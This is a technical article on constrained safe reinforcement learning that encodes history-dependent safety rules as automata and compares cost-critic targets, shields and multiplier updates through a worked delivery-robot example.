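# Learning cost values over environment and safety-automaton states

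## Safety rules as automata, and the costs they produce

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high numerical rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. In one branch of the field, the agent must keep a second number, a cost, within a budget while it collects as much reward as it can. Many safety rules fit this scheme awkwardly because the harm in an action depends on what happened earlier. For example, a delivery robot may drive onto carpet, but not with wet wheels, and its current position does not show whether it has just crossed a puddle. A finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur, can record this history. The agent can then learn the cost of its actions over pairs of environment and automaton states.

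### Rewards, policies and Q-learning

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a reward function r(s, a, s′), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state s′ depend only on the current state s and the action a, whatever path led to s.

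A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, so that at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

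Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that does not know p cannot compute the sum, but it can sample it. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates and, after each observed transition, moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards the sampled right-hand side:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

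The table converges to the optimal values if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning it can learn from transitions generated by any policy, including those with actions the current policy would never choose.

### Reward under a cost budget

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions of the same form as the reward, each with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the general version; a single cost c with a single budget d is enough here. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π in reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost. The problem is then:

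maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The constrained optimum refers to both the policies that solve the constrained problem and the reward they reach. Costs have value functions just as rewards do, and a cost critic, Q_c, is a learned estimate of the cost that follows an action. Algorithms commonly enforce the budget through a multiplier λ, which sets the weight on each unit of cost and rises while the policy exceeds the budget.

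A finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but adding a budget can mean that the best policy has to choose actions at random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which shows that a finite constrained problem has an optimal policy that follows the same rule at every time step, though the rule may be random. The survey ties the randomness to problems with several constraints, but one constraint is enough, as the robot's case will show.

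### From rule to automaton

Each step of an episode produces a set of events, possibly empty, and the sequence of these sets over the episode is called a trace. A rule separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. It is a safety property if every unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Katoen, in *Model Checking*, calls such a beginning a bad prefix. "The robot must eventually deliver" is not a safety property, since a robot that has not yet delivered may still do so, but adding a deadline makes it one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a deadline rule in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps.

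A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes. According to Kfoury's lecture handout *regular safety properties*, all rules of the form "never enter this state" are regular. The rule "never drop off more parcels than you have picked up" is not regular if the number of parcels is unlimited, because the automaton would need a state for every possible count.

The automaton for a regular rule has a finite set Q of states (unrelated to the Q-function), a starting state, a transition function δ that maps the current state and the latest events to the next state, and one or more violation states. Once the automaton enters a violation state, it stays in violation, because a bad prefix is by definition one that no later events can turn into an acceptable trace.

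The robot's rule is that after driving through water it must not enter carpet until it has used a drying mat. Three states are enough:

| Current state | after "water" | after "mat" | after "carpet" | after no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, dry | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1, wet | q1 | q0 | q2 | q1 |
| q2, violated | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 |

The shortest bad prefix is water, then carpet. The sequence water, mat, carpet is harmless.

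The labelling function L(s, a, s′) maps each environment transition to the events that occur on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues label transitions, while Goodall and Belardinelli label only states. Labelling also keeps the automaton small when the environment is large or continuous. For example, in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) round the strongest reading from a simulated robot's hazard sensors to one of ten values, and their automaton reads only this value. Everything that follows depends on the labels. If the labelling misses a puddle, the automaton stays in q0, and a policy that looks perfectly safe in the product can still damage the carpet.

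The floor has six places: a start, a puddle, a stretch of bare floor, a fork, a carpet and a mat. From the start, the robot rolls through the puddle with probability 0.2 and over the bare floor with probability 0.8. Both lead to the fork, where the robot makes its only decision. The route over the carpet gives a reward of 10 and breaks the rule if the wheels are wet. The detour over the mat gives a reward of 5 and never breaks the rule. The delivery ends after either route. The budget is d = 0.1, and γ = 1 because the episodes are short.

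### The product, and why the cost needs it

Pairing each environment state with each automaton state gives the product states (s, q). The environment moves as before and the automaton follows:

p((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The product is again an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this for reward machines, which are automata that output rewards instead of costs. They also observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine running alongside. Q-learning and the theory of constrained MDPs therefore apply to the product without change. In the robot's case, the product has 6 × 3 = 18 states, but only eight can occur. For example, the robot is never in the puddle with dry wheels.

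Let the cost be 1 on the step where the automaton enters a violation state and 0 on every other step. This cost is a well-defined function over product states, where the step onto the carpet costs 0 from (fork, q0) and 1 from (fork, q1). It is not a function over environment states alone, because the same transition (fork, drive on, carpet) would need both values. A critic given only the environment state will learn an average, here 0.2. That average depends on how often the robot arrives wet, so in a building with a choice of corridors it would shift whenever the policy did.

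Quint and colleagues compose the cost from labelling, automaton and charge, but write it a little loosely as a function of the environment transition alone, although it also depends on the automaton state carried over from earlier steps. They use the standard remedy of appending that state to the agent's observation. For tasks with image input, Goodall and Belardinelli instead train a recurrent network to predict the cost, without constructing the product of environment and automaton. The network's internal state summarises past observations, but it lacks the exactness of the automaton state, which records precisely the part of the past that is relevant to the rule.

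The product also turns a question about whole histories into one about arriving somewhere. The probability that a policy breaks the rule equals the probability that it reaches a violation state in the product. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a version of this textbook theorem in three moves:

1. The automaton is deterministic, so each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the product.
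2. The environment path breaks the rule exactly when the product path enters a violation state. A bad prefix puts the automaton there, and since it never leaves, no later event can cancel the violation.
3. The automaton adds no randomness of its own, so matching sets of paths have equal probability.

The probability of reaching a set of states is much easier to compute than the probability that a history has a given property. Katoen notes in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that reachability probabilities are the unique solution of a system of linear equations. For a fixed policy, let u(s, q) be the probability of ever reaching violation from (s, q). Then u is 1 in violation states, 0 in states that cannot reach violation, and elsewhere the expected value of u at the next product state.

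Because the robot incurs the cost at most once per episode, the total cost is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the expected total J_c(π) is therefore the probability of a violation. With γ below 1, late violations would count for less than early ones, and the critic would no longer estimate that probability. Goodall and Belardinelli raise a common objection to constrained MDPs, that they enforce safety only in expectation. This is a fair concern when costs accumulate over an episode, because a low average can conceal a very bad episode. But when the cost is incurred at most once and is undiscounted, the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d is equivalent to their own requirement that the rule hold with probability at least 1 − d. A budget of d = 0.1 still allows the robot to ruin a carpet in one delivery out of ten on average.

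### What the automaton state is worth to the robot

Suppose first that the policy's only input is the environment state. Its one choice at the fork is the probability x of taking the carpet. The expected reward is 10x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 5x. The wheels are wet a fifth of the time, and the environment state does not show when, so the violation probability is 0.2x. The budget requires 0.2x ≤ 0.1, so x is at most one half. The best policy therefore takes the carpet half the time, for an expected reward of 7.5.

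With the automaton state it has two numbers to choose, x₀ when dry and x₁ when wet. The expected reward is 5 + 5(0.8x₀ + 0.2x₁) and the violation probability is 0.2x₁. Taking the carpet when dry costs nothing, so x₀ = 1. The budget again allows x₁ = 0.5. The robot takes the carpet whenever it is dry and half the time when it is wet, and it earns

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 9.5

Both policies break the rule in exactly one delivery in ten. The first robot earns 2 points less because it sometimes detours over the mat with dry wheels. It arrives dry in 0.8 of deliveries, detours in half of those, and loses 5 points each time. Using more of the history would not beat 9.5 either, since Altman's result shows that some policy that depends only on the current product state is optimal. For rules richer than "never enter this state", Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a policy over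 environment states alone may miss the required safety level, or meet it at a loss of reward.

The coin toss also matters, because the best deterministic policy within the budget takes the carpet when dry and the mat when wet, which earns 9 and uses none of the budget.

The benefit of tracking the automaton state depends on the budget d. For any d between 0 and 0.2, the optimum is 5 + 25d without it and 9 + 5d with it. The gap is largest, at 4 points, when no violation is acceptable (d = 0). It closes at d = 0.2, where the robot may take the carpet every time and tracking whether its wheels are wet no longer helps. The product is therefore most useful under strict rules, where learning on it is also hardest.

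### Rare violations and a larger table

One difficulty is that violations are rare. The cost is zero on nearly every step, so nearly all of the critic's updates contain no information about danger. A robot that picks its route at random breaks the rule once in ten deliveries, which is manageable. In the small Pacman game among Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments, the required safety probability is 0.99, so a policy that just meets it produces one violation per hundred episodes. As the policy improves, it generates less data about violations for the critic to learn from. Quint and colleagues also note that a penalty large enough to keep violations infrequent can be much larger than the reward, and the agent may then settle early on a needlessly cautious policy and stop exploring. Shaping the cost by distance to violation is meant to help by assigning a cost to steps towards a violation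 before one happens.

The other difficulty is the size of the product, which has |S| × |Q| states. Deadlines add many states, because the automaton needs a separate one for each number of steps remaining. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's grid worlds, an agent that enters a bomb cell must reach a certain other kind of cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states. The grid has 225 cells and the agent has five actions, so a table with one entry per state and action grows from 1,125 entries to 24,750.

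Theory suggests that the amount of experience needed grows in proportion to the number of automaton states, |Q|. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best reward, and at most ε over budget, in about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes of H steps each, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for unconstrained MDPs. If the policy must stay within the budget, the number of episodes becomes |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget (0.1 for the robot, whose safest policy has zero cost). Both expressions are linear in the number of states, so learning on the product instead of the environment multiplies them by |Q|.

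That factor of 22 applies only if the learner treats all product states as unrelated. In fact, p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on q (the floor is equally slippery in q0 and q1), and the designer already knows δ and L. The model-based variant of Goodall and Belardinelli's method uses this structure, so the number of visits required for its safety guarantee depends on |S| and |A| but not on |Q|. Relabelling is meant to give the same saving without a model, by reusing each observed transition for every state the automaton could have been in.

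## Choosing what the cost critic estimates

Relabelling and shaping both change the critic's updates, so it matters first what those updates estimate. As in Q-learning, each transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′) moves one table entry, Q_c(s, q, a), part of the way towards a target y. Different formulas for y make the table estimate different quantities, and with some formulas the result also depends on the table's initial values. The usual safeguard against this dependence is to use an update that is a contraction. A sweep applies the expected update to every entry of a table. The update is a contraction if a sweep always multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeated sweeps then bring every starting table to the same fixed point, which is the only table that a sweep leaves unchanged.

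### The discounted sum of costs

Constrained MDPs usually treat cost exactly as they treat reward:

y = c + γ · Q_c(s′, q′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the observed step and a′ is the action the current policy picks next. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, this update is a contraction with factor γ, and the table converges to the expected discounted cost.

The discounted cost gives too little weight to late violations. With the robot's cost of 1 on entering violation and γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.134. If the delivery robot worked in a large building and met the carpet at step 200, it could ruin the carpet in nearly three out of four deliveries and still meet a budget of 0.1 on the discounted cost. From step 230 onwards, even a certain violation would fit the budget. Discounting also distorts how policies are ranked. An even chance of a violation at step 10 has an expected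 discounted cost of 0.45, more than three times that of a certain violation at step 200, so an agent can lower its cost by postponing harm instead of avoiding it.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. On that reading, the discounted cost is exactly the probability that a violation happens before the episode stops at random. At γ = 0.99, the episode stops after 100 steps on average, so limiting this probability is reasonable when the hazards lie well within 100 steps.

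Raising γ gives late violations more weight but slows learning. At γ = 0.999, the violation at step 200 counts as 0.82. But each sweep is guaranteed to shrink the error by only 0.1%, so cutting the initial error to a hundredth of its size can take about 4,600 sweeps instead of 460.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) met a similar problem with rewards in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Their agent must satisfy a task written in temporal logic, and an automaton tracks its progress. The agent succeeds if it visits certain goal states of the automaton infinitely often, and it earns a reward of 1 at each visit.

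Their example has two actions. Action A always succeeds and then returns to a goal state every second step. Action B succeeds with probability 0.6 and then stays in a goal state, but otherwise fails permanently. At γ = 0.99, ordinary discounting values A at about 50 and B at 60, so the agent prefers the action that fails 40% of the time. They instead discount only on steps spent in goal states, so the time between visits no longer lowers the value. This raises A's value to 100 and leaves B's at 60.

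Goodall and Belardinelli use the same device for costs, with violation states in place of goal states. They charge a cost of 1 on every step that ends in a violation state, and use the target

y = c + γ(q′) · min Q_c(s′, q′, a′)

where γ(q′) is γ if q′ is a violation state and 1 otherwise. The minimum runs over next actions a′, because they want the risk of the safest policy. To evaluate the current policy instead, one puts its own next action in place of the minimum.

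The automaton never leaves violation, so every violating path has a cost of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no matter when the violation occurs. Every other path has a cost of 0. The table therefore estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the estimates range from 0 to 100, and the robot's budget of 0.1 becomes 10.

This relation is exact for safety rules but not for the original tasks. Voloshin and colleagues bound the gap between (1 − γ) times the value and the success probability by log(1/γ) · O, where O is the expected number of visits to goal states on runs that eventually fail. The bound includes O because these runs still collect some reward. For a safety automaton, the corresponding runs are those that never break the rule. They never visit violation states, so O is zero and any γ below 1 gives the right probability.

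Therefore, γ only sets the scale here. The robot's undiscounted cost measures the same probability on a scale from 0 to 1, which the numbers below use. A drawback of both versions is that the update is not a contraction, because the factor is 1 outside the violation states.

### How an undiscounted critic gets stuck

Suppose the robot is at the fork with wet wheels, and someone has removed the mat. It can "stay", which leaves it at the fork and carries no risk. Or it can "go", which ends the delivery and breaks the rule with probability 0.3. For the safest policy, the undiscounted equations are

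Q_c(stay) = min{ Q_c(stay), Q_c(go) }

Q_c(go) = 0.3

The robot can stay forever, so the correct value for "stay" is 0. But every number from 0 to 0.3 satisfies the first equation. Which one the critic reaches depends on where the table starts:

| Starting table | after one sweep | after two sweeps | afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| all entries 1 | stay 1, go 0.3 | stay 0.3, go 0.3 | no change |
| all entries 0.2 | stay 0.2, go 0.3 | stay 0.2, go 0.3 | no change |
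| all entries 0 | stay 0, go 0.3 | stay 0, go 0.3 | no change |

In the first row, the critic's estimates are equally high for both actions, so a backup policy that relies on them may well choose "go". Learning from sampled transitions makes the result less predictable. The entry for "stay" can fall but never rise, so each chance dip in the estimate for "go" may lower it slightly. Its final value is at or below 0.3, and how far below depends on chance.

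The correct values form the least fixed point, which is the smallest non-negative table that a sweep leaves unchanged. After n sweeps from 0, each entry equals the lowest achievable probability of a violation within n steps, and this probability never decreases as n grows. If one table is nowhere larger than another, the same holds after a sweep, so the entries never exceed those of any fixed point. They therefore converge to the least fixed point. If the table starts too high, its entries instead decrease to the first fixed point they reach, which may not be the least one.

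Goodall and Belardinelli start their table at 0 and acknowledge that the update is not a contraction. In their convergence proof, they nevertheless claim that the fixed point is unique if the product contains a safe region that the agent never has to leave. The stay/go example satisfies this condition but has infinitely many fixed points. Their procedure still gives the right answer in the example because the table starts at 0.

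Evaluating a fixed policy can go wrong in the same way. If the policy always stays, the equation reduces to Q_c(stay) = Q_c(stay), and the table keeps its initial value. The linear equations for the violation probability u in the previous section avoid this by setting u = 0 in all states that cannot reach violation, but a learner without a model does not know in advance which states those are. Neural networks make this harder because their initial outputs are rarely exactly 0 and training on one state changes the estimates for others. If such a change raises the estimate around a safe loop, the undiscounted update does not bring it back down.

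A discount removes the problem. With γ = 0.99, the equation for "stay" has 0 as its only solution. A table that starts at 1 drops to 0.297 on the second sweep and then loses 1% per sweep, so it takes about 340 sweeps to fall below 0.01. Of the two targets so far, the discounted one gives an answer that does not depend on the table's starting values, but it undercounts late violations.

### Counting violations within a fixed number of steps

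A time limit is another solution, but it changes the quantity being estimated, sometimes by a lot. For example, a policy that chooses "go" with probability 0.01 on each step will go sooner or later, so its eventual risk is 0.3, the same as for going at once. Its risk within 50 steps is only 0.12.

For their model-free variant, Goodall and Belardinelli learn a separate level of the table for each number of steps remaining. With a look-ahead of N steps, the levels run from i = 0 to N − 1:

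Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s, q, a) = E[ max{ c, Q⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾(s′, q′, a*) } ]

Level N is 0 everywhere, and a* is the next action of the learned backup policy. The maximum replaces the sum. If the step ends in a violation, c is 1 and so is the result, whatever follows. Otherwise c is 0 and the result is the risk over the remaining steps. Each path counts at most once, so all entries lie between 0 and 1, and Q⁽⁰⁾ is the probability of a violation within N steps of taking action a.

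Each level's update uses only entries from the next level, and the entries at level N are zero, so no entry depends on itself. For a fixed backup policy, the expected update therefore gives exact values after N sweeps from any starting table, even though the error need not shrink by a constant factor with each sweep. In the example, "stay" gets the value 0 at every level as long as the backup policy stays.

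That last condition matters because Goodall and Belardinelli take a* from a separate table trained with eventual discounting. If that table started too high, it may give "go" the same value as "stay", and a* may then be "go". The finite-horizon values would then be correct estimates of the risk under a bad backup policy, and "stay" would have a risk of 0.3. Their method therefore still relies on starting the other table at 0. Taking the minimum over next actions at level i + 1, instead of taking a* from the other table, would remove this dependence.

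The look-ahead needs more memory and leaves out violations beyond its last step. The grid world with the 22-state bomb rule needed 24,750 table entries, and a look-ahead of ten steps raises this to 247,500. With N = 50, a certain violation at step 200 has an estimated risk of 0, which is less accurate than the 0.134 that discounting gave it.

To handle the cut-off, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that whenever an action's eventual risk reaches the allowed threshold, its risk within N steps does too. Their example is a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and will hit an obstacle within a bounded time. They suggest either raising N until the agent meets the required safety level or setting it to the greatest distance from the automaton's starting state to violation.

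The second suggestion suits deadline rules, because their automata advance on every step. For the Seaquest rule, which has a 30-step deadline, the deep-learning version of the method looks 50 steps ahead. The suggestion works poorly for the wet-floor rule. That rule's automaton is only two events from violation, water and then carpet, but the agent may spend hundreds of steps on bare floor between them.

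### The worst safety margin ahead

The targets so far use a cost of 0 or 1, which is the same for a robot that passes a hand's breadth from the carpet and one that stays metres away. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use a graded signal in their algorithm ACQL. For each automaton state they derive the condition that must hold to avoid violation. They then measure how far the environment is from breaking it, with positive numbers for safe and negative for unsafe. Call this number the margin m. The critic estimates the smallest margin that the current policy will encounter, and the agent may only take actions for which the estimate is above a limit, normally 0. The target is

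y = (1 − γ_c) · m + γ_c · min{ m, Q_c(s′, q′, a′) }

where γ_c is a separate discount for safety. At γ_c = 1, the target is simply the smaller of the present margin and the estimated worst margin later. That update is not a contraction. For γ_c below 1 and a fixed policy it is one, since taking the minimum with m never widens the difference between two tables.

Discounting also reduces the effect of late violations here. Suppose the margin is 1 for 200 steps and then −1. At γ_c = 0.99, the estimate at the first step is 1 − 2 × 0.134 = 0.73, which still indicates safety. The estimate turns negative only when the violation is at most 68 steps away. Manganaris and colleagues therefore raise γ_c gradually towards 1 during training. This also helps with the trap described above, because each γ_c below 1 has only one solution, and following that solution as γ_c rises selects one of the many fixed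 points at γ_c = 1.

The bigger problem for a budget is that the expected margin doesn't measure the probability of a violation. In the simplest case, where m is 1 while the rule holds and −1 once it is broken, the expected worst margin is 1 − 2p for a violation probability p. The "go" action with risk 0.3 scores 0.4 and passes the usual limit of 0, but a budget of 0.1 would need a limit of 0.8. With graded margins no such conversion exists, because a few shallow violations and a single deep one can have the same average.

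Random transitions cause another error. Imagine that the wet robot passes 0.2 metres from the carpet and then moves to a spot 1 metre away from it. From there, it stays 1 metre clear in half of all runs and slides half a metre onto the carpet in the other half. The worst margin from the first position is 0.2 or −0.5, which averages −0.15. The backup proceeds differently:

1. At the second position, it averages the two outcomes, 1 and −0.5, to 0.25.
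2. At the first position, it takes the smaller of 0.2 and 0.25, which is 0.2.

The estimate indicates safety when the true expected worst margin is negative. This happens because the backup compares the present margin with an average over futures, instead of making the comparison within each future and then averaging. Manganaris and colleagues state that their backup gives the expected worst margin in the limit γ_c → 1. That holds when the transitions and the policy are deterministic, but in general the backup gives that value or a higher one. The finite-horizon backup has a similar form but avoids the error because its cost is always 0 or 1.

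Despite these problems, the worst-margin target did much better than a discounted sum in the one direct comparison that Manganaris and colleagues report. They ran ACQL with each target on simulated navigation tasks with safety constraints, and 75.4% of test runs satisfied the whole specification with the worst margin, compared with 4.6% with the sum. However, they chose the cost limit for the sum from 0, 10, 40 and 60. Limits of that size suggest a cost that builds up over many steps, so the result is weak evidence about a cost of 1 charged once per episode. A graded margin also provides information at every step, which a 0/1 cost does not, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of using the minimum.

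Rao and colleagues propose a newer option that merges reward and safety into one value function. Without the adversarial disturbances that their full version includes, the equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, m } + γ · min{ r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a) }

Q_safe is the discounted worst margin under the policy that is greedy for Q. The inner minimum caps the task value at the safety value, so an action with high reward but a poor safety value gets a low score. No multiplier is needed, but rewards and margins must be on comparable scales, so Rao and colleagues rescale the margin.

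Each half of the scheme is a contraction when the other is held fixed, but the two together may not be, because a small change in Q can switch the greedy action and make Q_safe jump. Rao and colleagues therefore learn Q_safe quickly and Q slowly, and prove convergence to a set of solutions.

This operator is designed to prevent all violations, so it cannot make use of a budget. On the delivery robot, a method with no violations would earn 9, while the best policy with a budget of 0.1 would earn 9.5. Q_safe also averages over next states before taking a minimum, so a positive value does not rule out violations when transitions are random. The paper defines its margins only over environment states, but a history-dependent rule would need them over product states.

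### Whose risk the critic measures

The target determines how costs combine over time. The choice of next action a′ inside the target is a separate decision, and it determines whose risk the critic measures. There are three common choices:

- **The current policy.** The next action comes from the policy being trained. The critic then estimates what will happen if the agent carries on as it is.
- **The safest policy.** The next action is the one with the lowest estimated risk. The critic then estimates whether the agent can still get out of trouble after action a.
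- **The policy after replacement.** Some methods use a shield, a check that replaces an action when its estimated risk is too high. The critic then follows whatever the shield lets through or puts in its place.

A reckless version of the delivery robot always takes the carpet. Its current risk from the start is 0.2, the chance of rolling through the puddle. The safest policy has a risk of 0 because it detours over the mat when its wheels are wet. If a shield replaces "carpet" with "mat" whenever the wheels are wet, the risk after replacement is also 0.

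For a budget constraint, the critic should estimate the risk of the policy that acts. Without a shield, this is the current policy, because J_c(π) ≤ d constrains π. If the robot's designer used the safest-policy critic instead, the estimated cost at the start would be 0 whatever the robot did later. The multiplier would fall to 0, and the robot would take the carpet every time, earning 10 and breaking the rule twice as often as the budget allows. With a shield, the budget applies to the policy that results after the shield replaces actions. ACQL and the method of Rao and colleagues both evaluate the acting policy, whose actions already depend on the safety values.

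A shield, by contrast, must determine whether the robot can still avoid danger after an action, and the risk under the current policy can be misleading. At the start, the reckless robot's only available action has a risk of 0.2 under its current policy. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 would intervene there, although the robot could still choose at the fork to avoid all danger.

This is the core of Goodall and Belardinelli's objection to Recovery RL, an earlier method that also pairs a task policy with a recovery policy. They say its shield uses a critic for the policy after replacement, though elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as a critic for the task policy. The objection applies in either case. They define an action's safe set as the product states where taking the action and then following a given policy has a risk below a given threshold. This set is largest when the policy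 that follows is the safest one. A critic for any other policy can produce a smaller set, which makes the shield block actions from which the agent could have recovered.

The larger set needs stricter accounting of risk, though. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a route has two shortcuts in a row, each with a risk of 0.06 and a safe detour around it.

- A safest-policy critic rates the first shortcut at 0.06, since it assumes detours from then on. It rates the second at 0.06 as well. The shield allows both, and the total risk is 0.116.
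- A critic for the policy after replacement includes the second shortcut when it rates the first. It arrives at 0.116 and blocks the first shortcut, which leaves a total of 0.06.

Goodall and Belardinelli prevent the overrun by requiring the thresholds of all steps to add up to no more than the overall limit. An even split gives 0.05 per step in this example and blocks both shortcuts, and they concede that even splits are typically too cautious. In practice they also keep a running budget and subtract only the immediate risk of each action from it. This allows the first shortcut but leaves about 0.04, too little for the second, so the agent takes one shortcut, as it does with the critic they object to. Their objection is correct about the size of the safe set at a given threshold, but a larger set does not always yield a better policy when the total risk must stay within the limit.

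For a robot with a limit on its violation probability and no shield, these considerations favour assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 on entering violation, using the current policy's next action in the target, and initialising the cost values to 0. The table below compares the targets for a fixed policy.

| Target | Quantity measured | Contraction? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of costs | Probability of a violation before a random stop, after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average | Yes, with factor γ | Budgets where hazards lie well within 1/(1 − γ) steps |
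| Eventual discounting | Probability of ever breaking the rule, times 1/(1 − γ) | No; the table must start at 0 | Budgets on violation probability when violations may come late |
| Finite-horizon backup | Probability of a violation within N steps | Not by a constant factor, but exact after N sweeps | Shields, and rules with known deadlines |
| Worst future margin | Expected worst margin as γ_c → 1, if transitions and policy are deterministic | Yes for γ_c below 1, no at 1 | Rules that allow no violations, with a graded distance signal and little randomness |
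| Joint task and safety value | Task value, capped by the policy's safety value | Only while the safety value is held fixed | Rules that allow no violations, when a single value function should choose the actions |

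## Training the critic and using it to constrain the policy

With a cost of 1 on entering violation, one pass through the training loop has seven steps:

1. The agent takes an action a in the product state (s, q), and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
2. The labelling function maps this transition to its events.
3. The automaton reads the events and moves from q to q′. The cost c is 1 if this move enters a violation state and 0 otherwise.
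4. The agent stores the product transition (s, q, a, r, c, s′, q′).
5. It updates the reward critic Q_r and the cost critic Q_c from stored transitions.
6. It updates the policy, using both critics.
7. After a batch of complete episodes, it compares the share of episodes with a violation to the budget and adjusts the multiplier λ.

The automaton returns to its starting state when a new episode begins. Suppose the delivery robot rolls through the puddle and then takes the carpet. The agent stores three transitions:

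| Environment | Event | Automaton | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → puddle | water | q0 → q1 | 0 | 0 |
| puddle → fork | none | q1 → q1 | 0 | 0 |
| fork → carpet | carpet | q1 → q2 | 10 | 1 |

Only the last transition has a cost, so Q_c rises first for taking the carpet from (fork, q1). Further updates pass the estimate back to (puddle, q1) and then to (start, q0). The automaton must read the events before the agent picks its next action. Otherwise the policy would still receive q0 as the robot leaves the puddle, which would be a serious error if the carpet began immediately after the puddle.

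Step 3 assigns a cost only when the automaton enters the violation state. Quint and colleagues instead attach the cost to the automaton state itself. Their automaton for detecting left-right jerking can return to its starting state after a violation, so the total cost reflects the number of violations. A safety automaton never leaves the violation state, so with their scheme it would incur the cost on every remaining step, and the total would depend on how early the violation happened.

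### Updating the multiplier

The multiplier update in step 7 is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (observed violation rate − d))

where η is a small step size. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this update in their method PPO-LTL, with a separate multiplier for each rule. They build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy network directly and limits how far each update can change it. PPO works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO-LTL subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and trains the policy on the difference.

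Measuring the violation rate in real episodes, rather than estimating it from the critic, lets λ correct for a critic that is wrong by a constant factor. Suppose Q_c is twice the true risk everywhere. If the agent counts real violations, λ settles at half its usual value, the product λ · Q_c is unchanged, and the policy still meets the budget. If the agent uses the critic's estimate, it mistakes a true rate of 0.05 for 0.1. The robot then uses only half its budget and earns at most 9.25 instead of 9.5. Counting violations does not help if the critic overestimates risk in some product states and underestimates it in others, because the policy then takes its risks in the wrong states.

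Counting violations gives a noisy estimate of the violation rate. In a batch of 100 deliveries with a true violation rate of 0.1, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.03. At a true rate of 0.01, the limit in the small Pacman game, the standard error is also about 0.01. Strict limits therefore need large batches or a small η.

### Feeding the automaton state to a network

A table can have a separate entry for each automaton state, but a neural network needs numbers as input. The state is usually given as a one-hot code, a list with one position per state that contains a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The wet state q1, for example, becomes (0, 1, 0). Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 instead would imply an order and spacing that they don't have. In a driving simulator, Zhang and colleagues add the one-hot code to the camera data and the vehicle's own measurements.

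Quint and colleagues first compress the code by multiplying it by a matrix that turns |Q| positions into ⌊log₂|Q|⌋ numbers. They train this matrix together with the rest of the network. An automaton with 22 states is then represented by four input numbers, and the robot's automaton by one. In the Atari games, where the other input is an image, they attach these numbers after the last image-processing layer.

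In ACQL, Manganaris and colleagues give the network several output heads, which are separate final layers on top of shared ones. Each distinct safety condition has its own head, so automaton states with the same condition share one. This saves parameters but can discard information the critic needs. In an automaton for a 30-step deadline, only the last countdown state has a transition into violation. The earlier countdown states all have the same trivial condition, so they share a head. Unless the environment state includes a clock, the critic cannot distinguish 29 remaining steps from two.

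### A price on violations

The simplest policy to combine with a multiplier λ is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest Q_r − λ · Q_c in each product state. For the wet robot at the fork, the carpet scores 10 − λ and the mat scores 5. These are equal at λ = 5, the multiplier's value at the constrained optimum. The best reward, 9 + 5d, has the same slope in the budget d, so raising the budget by 0.01 adds 0.05 points. A dry robot takes the carpet for any λ, since it incurs no cost there.

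At any λ below 5, the greedy policy always takes the carpet, for a reward of 10 and a violation probability of 0.2. At any λ above 5, it takes the mat when wet, for a reward of 9 and no violations. No value of λ makes the policy choose the mat half the time, so it never achieves the optimum of 9.5.

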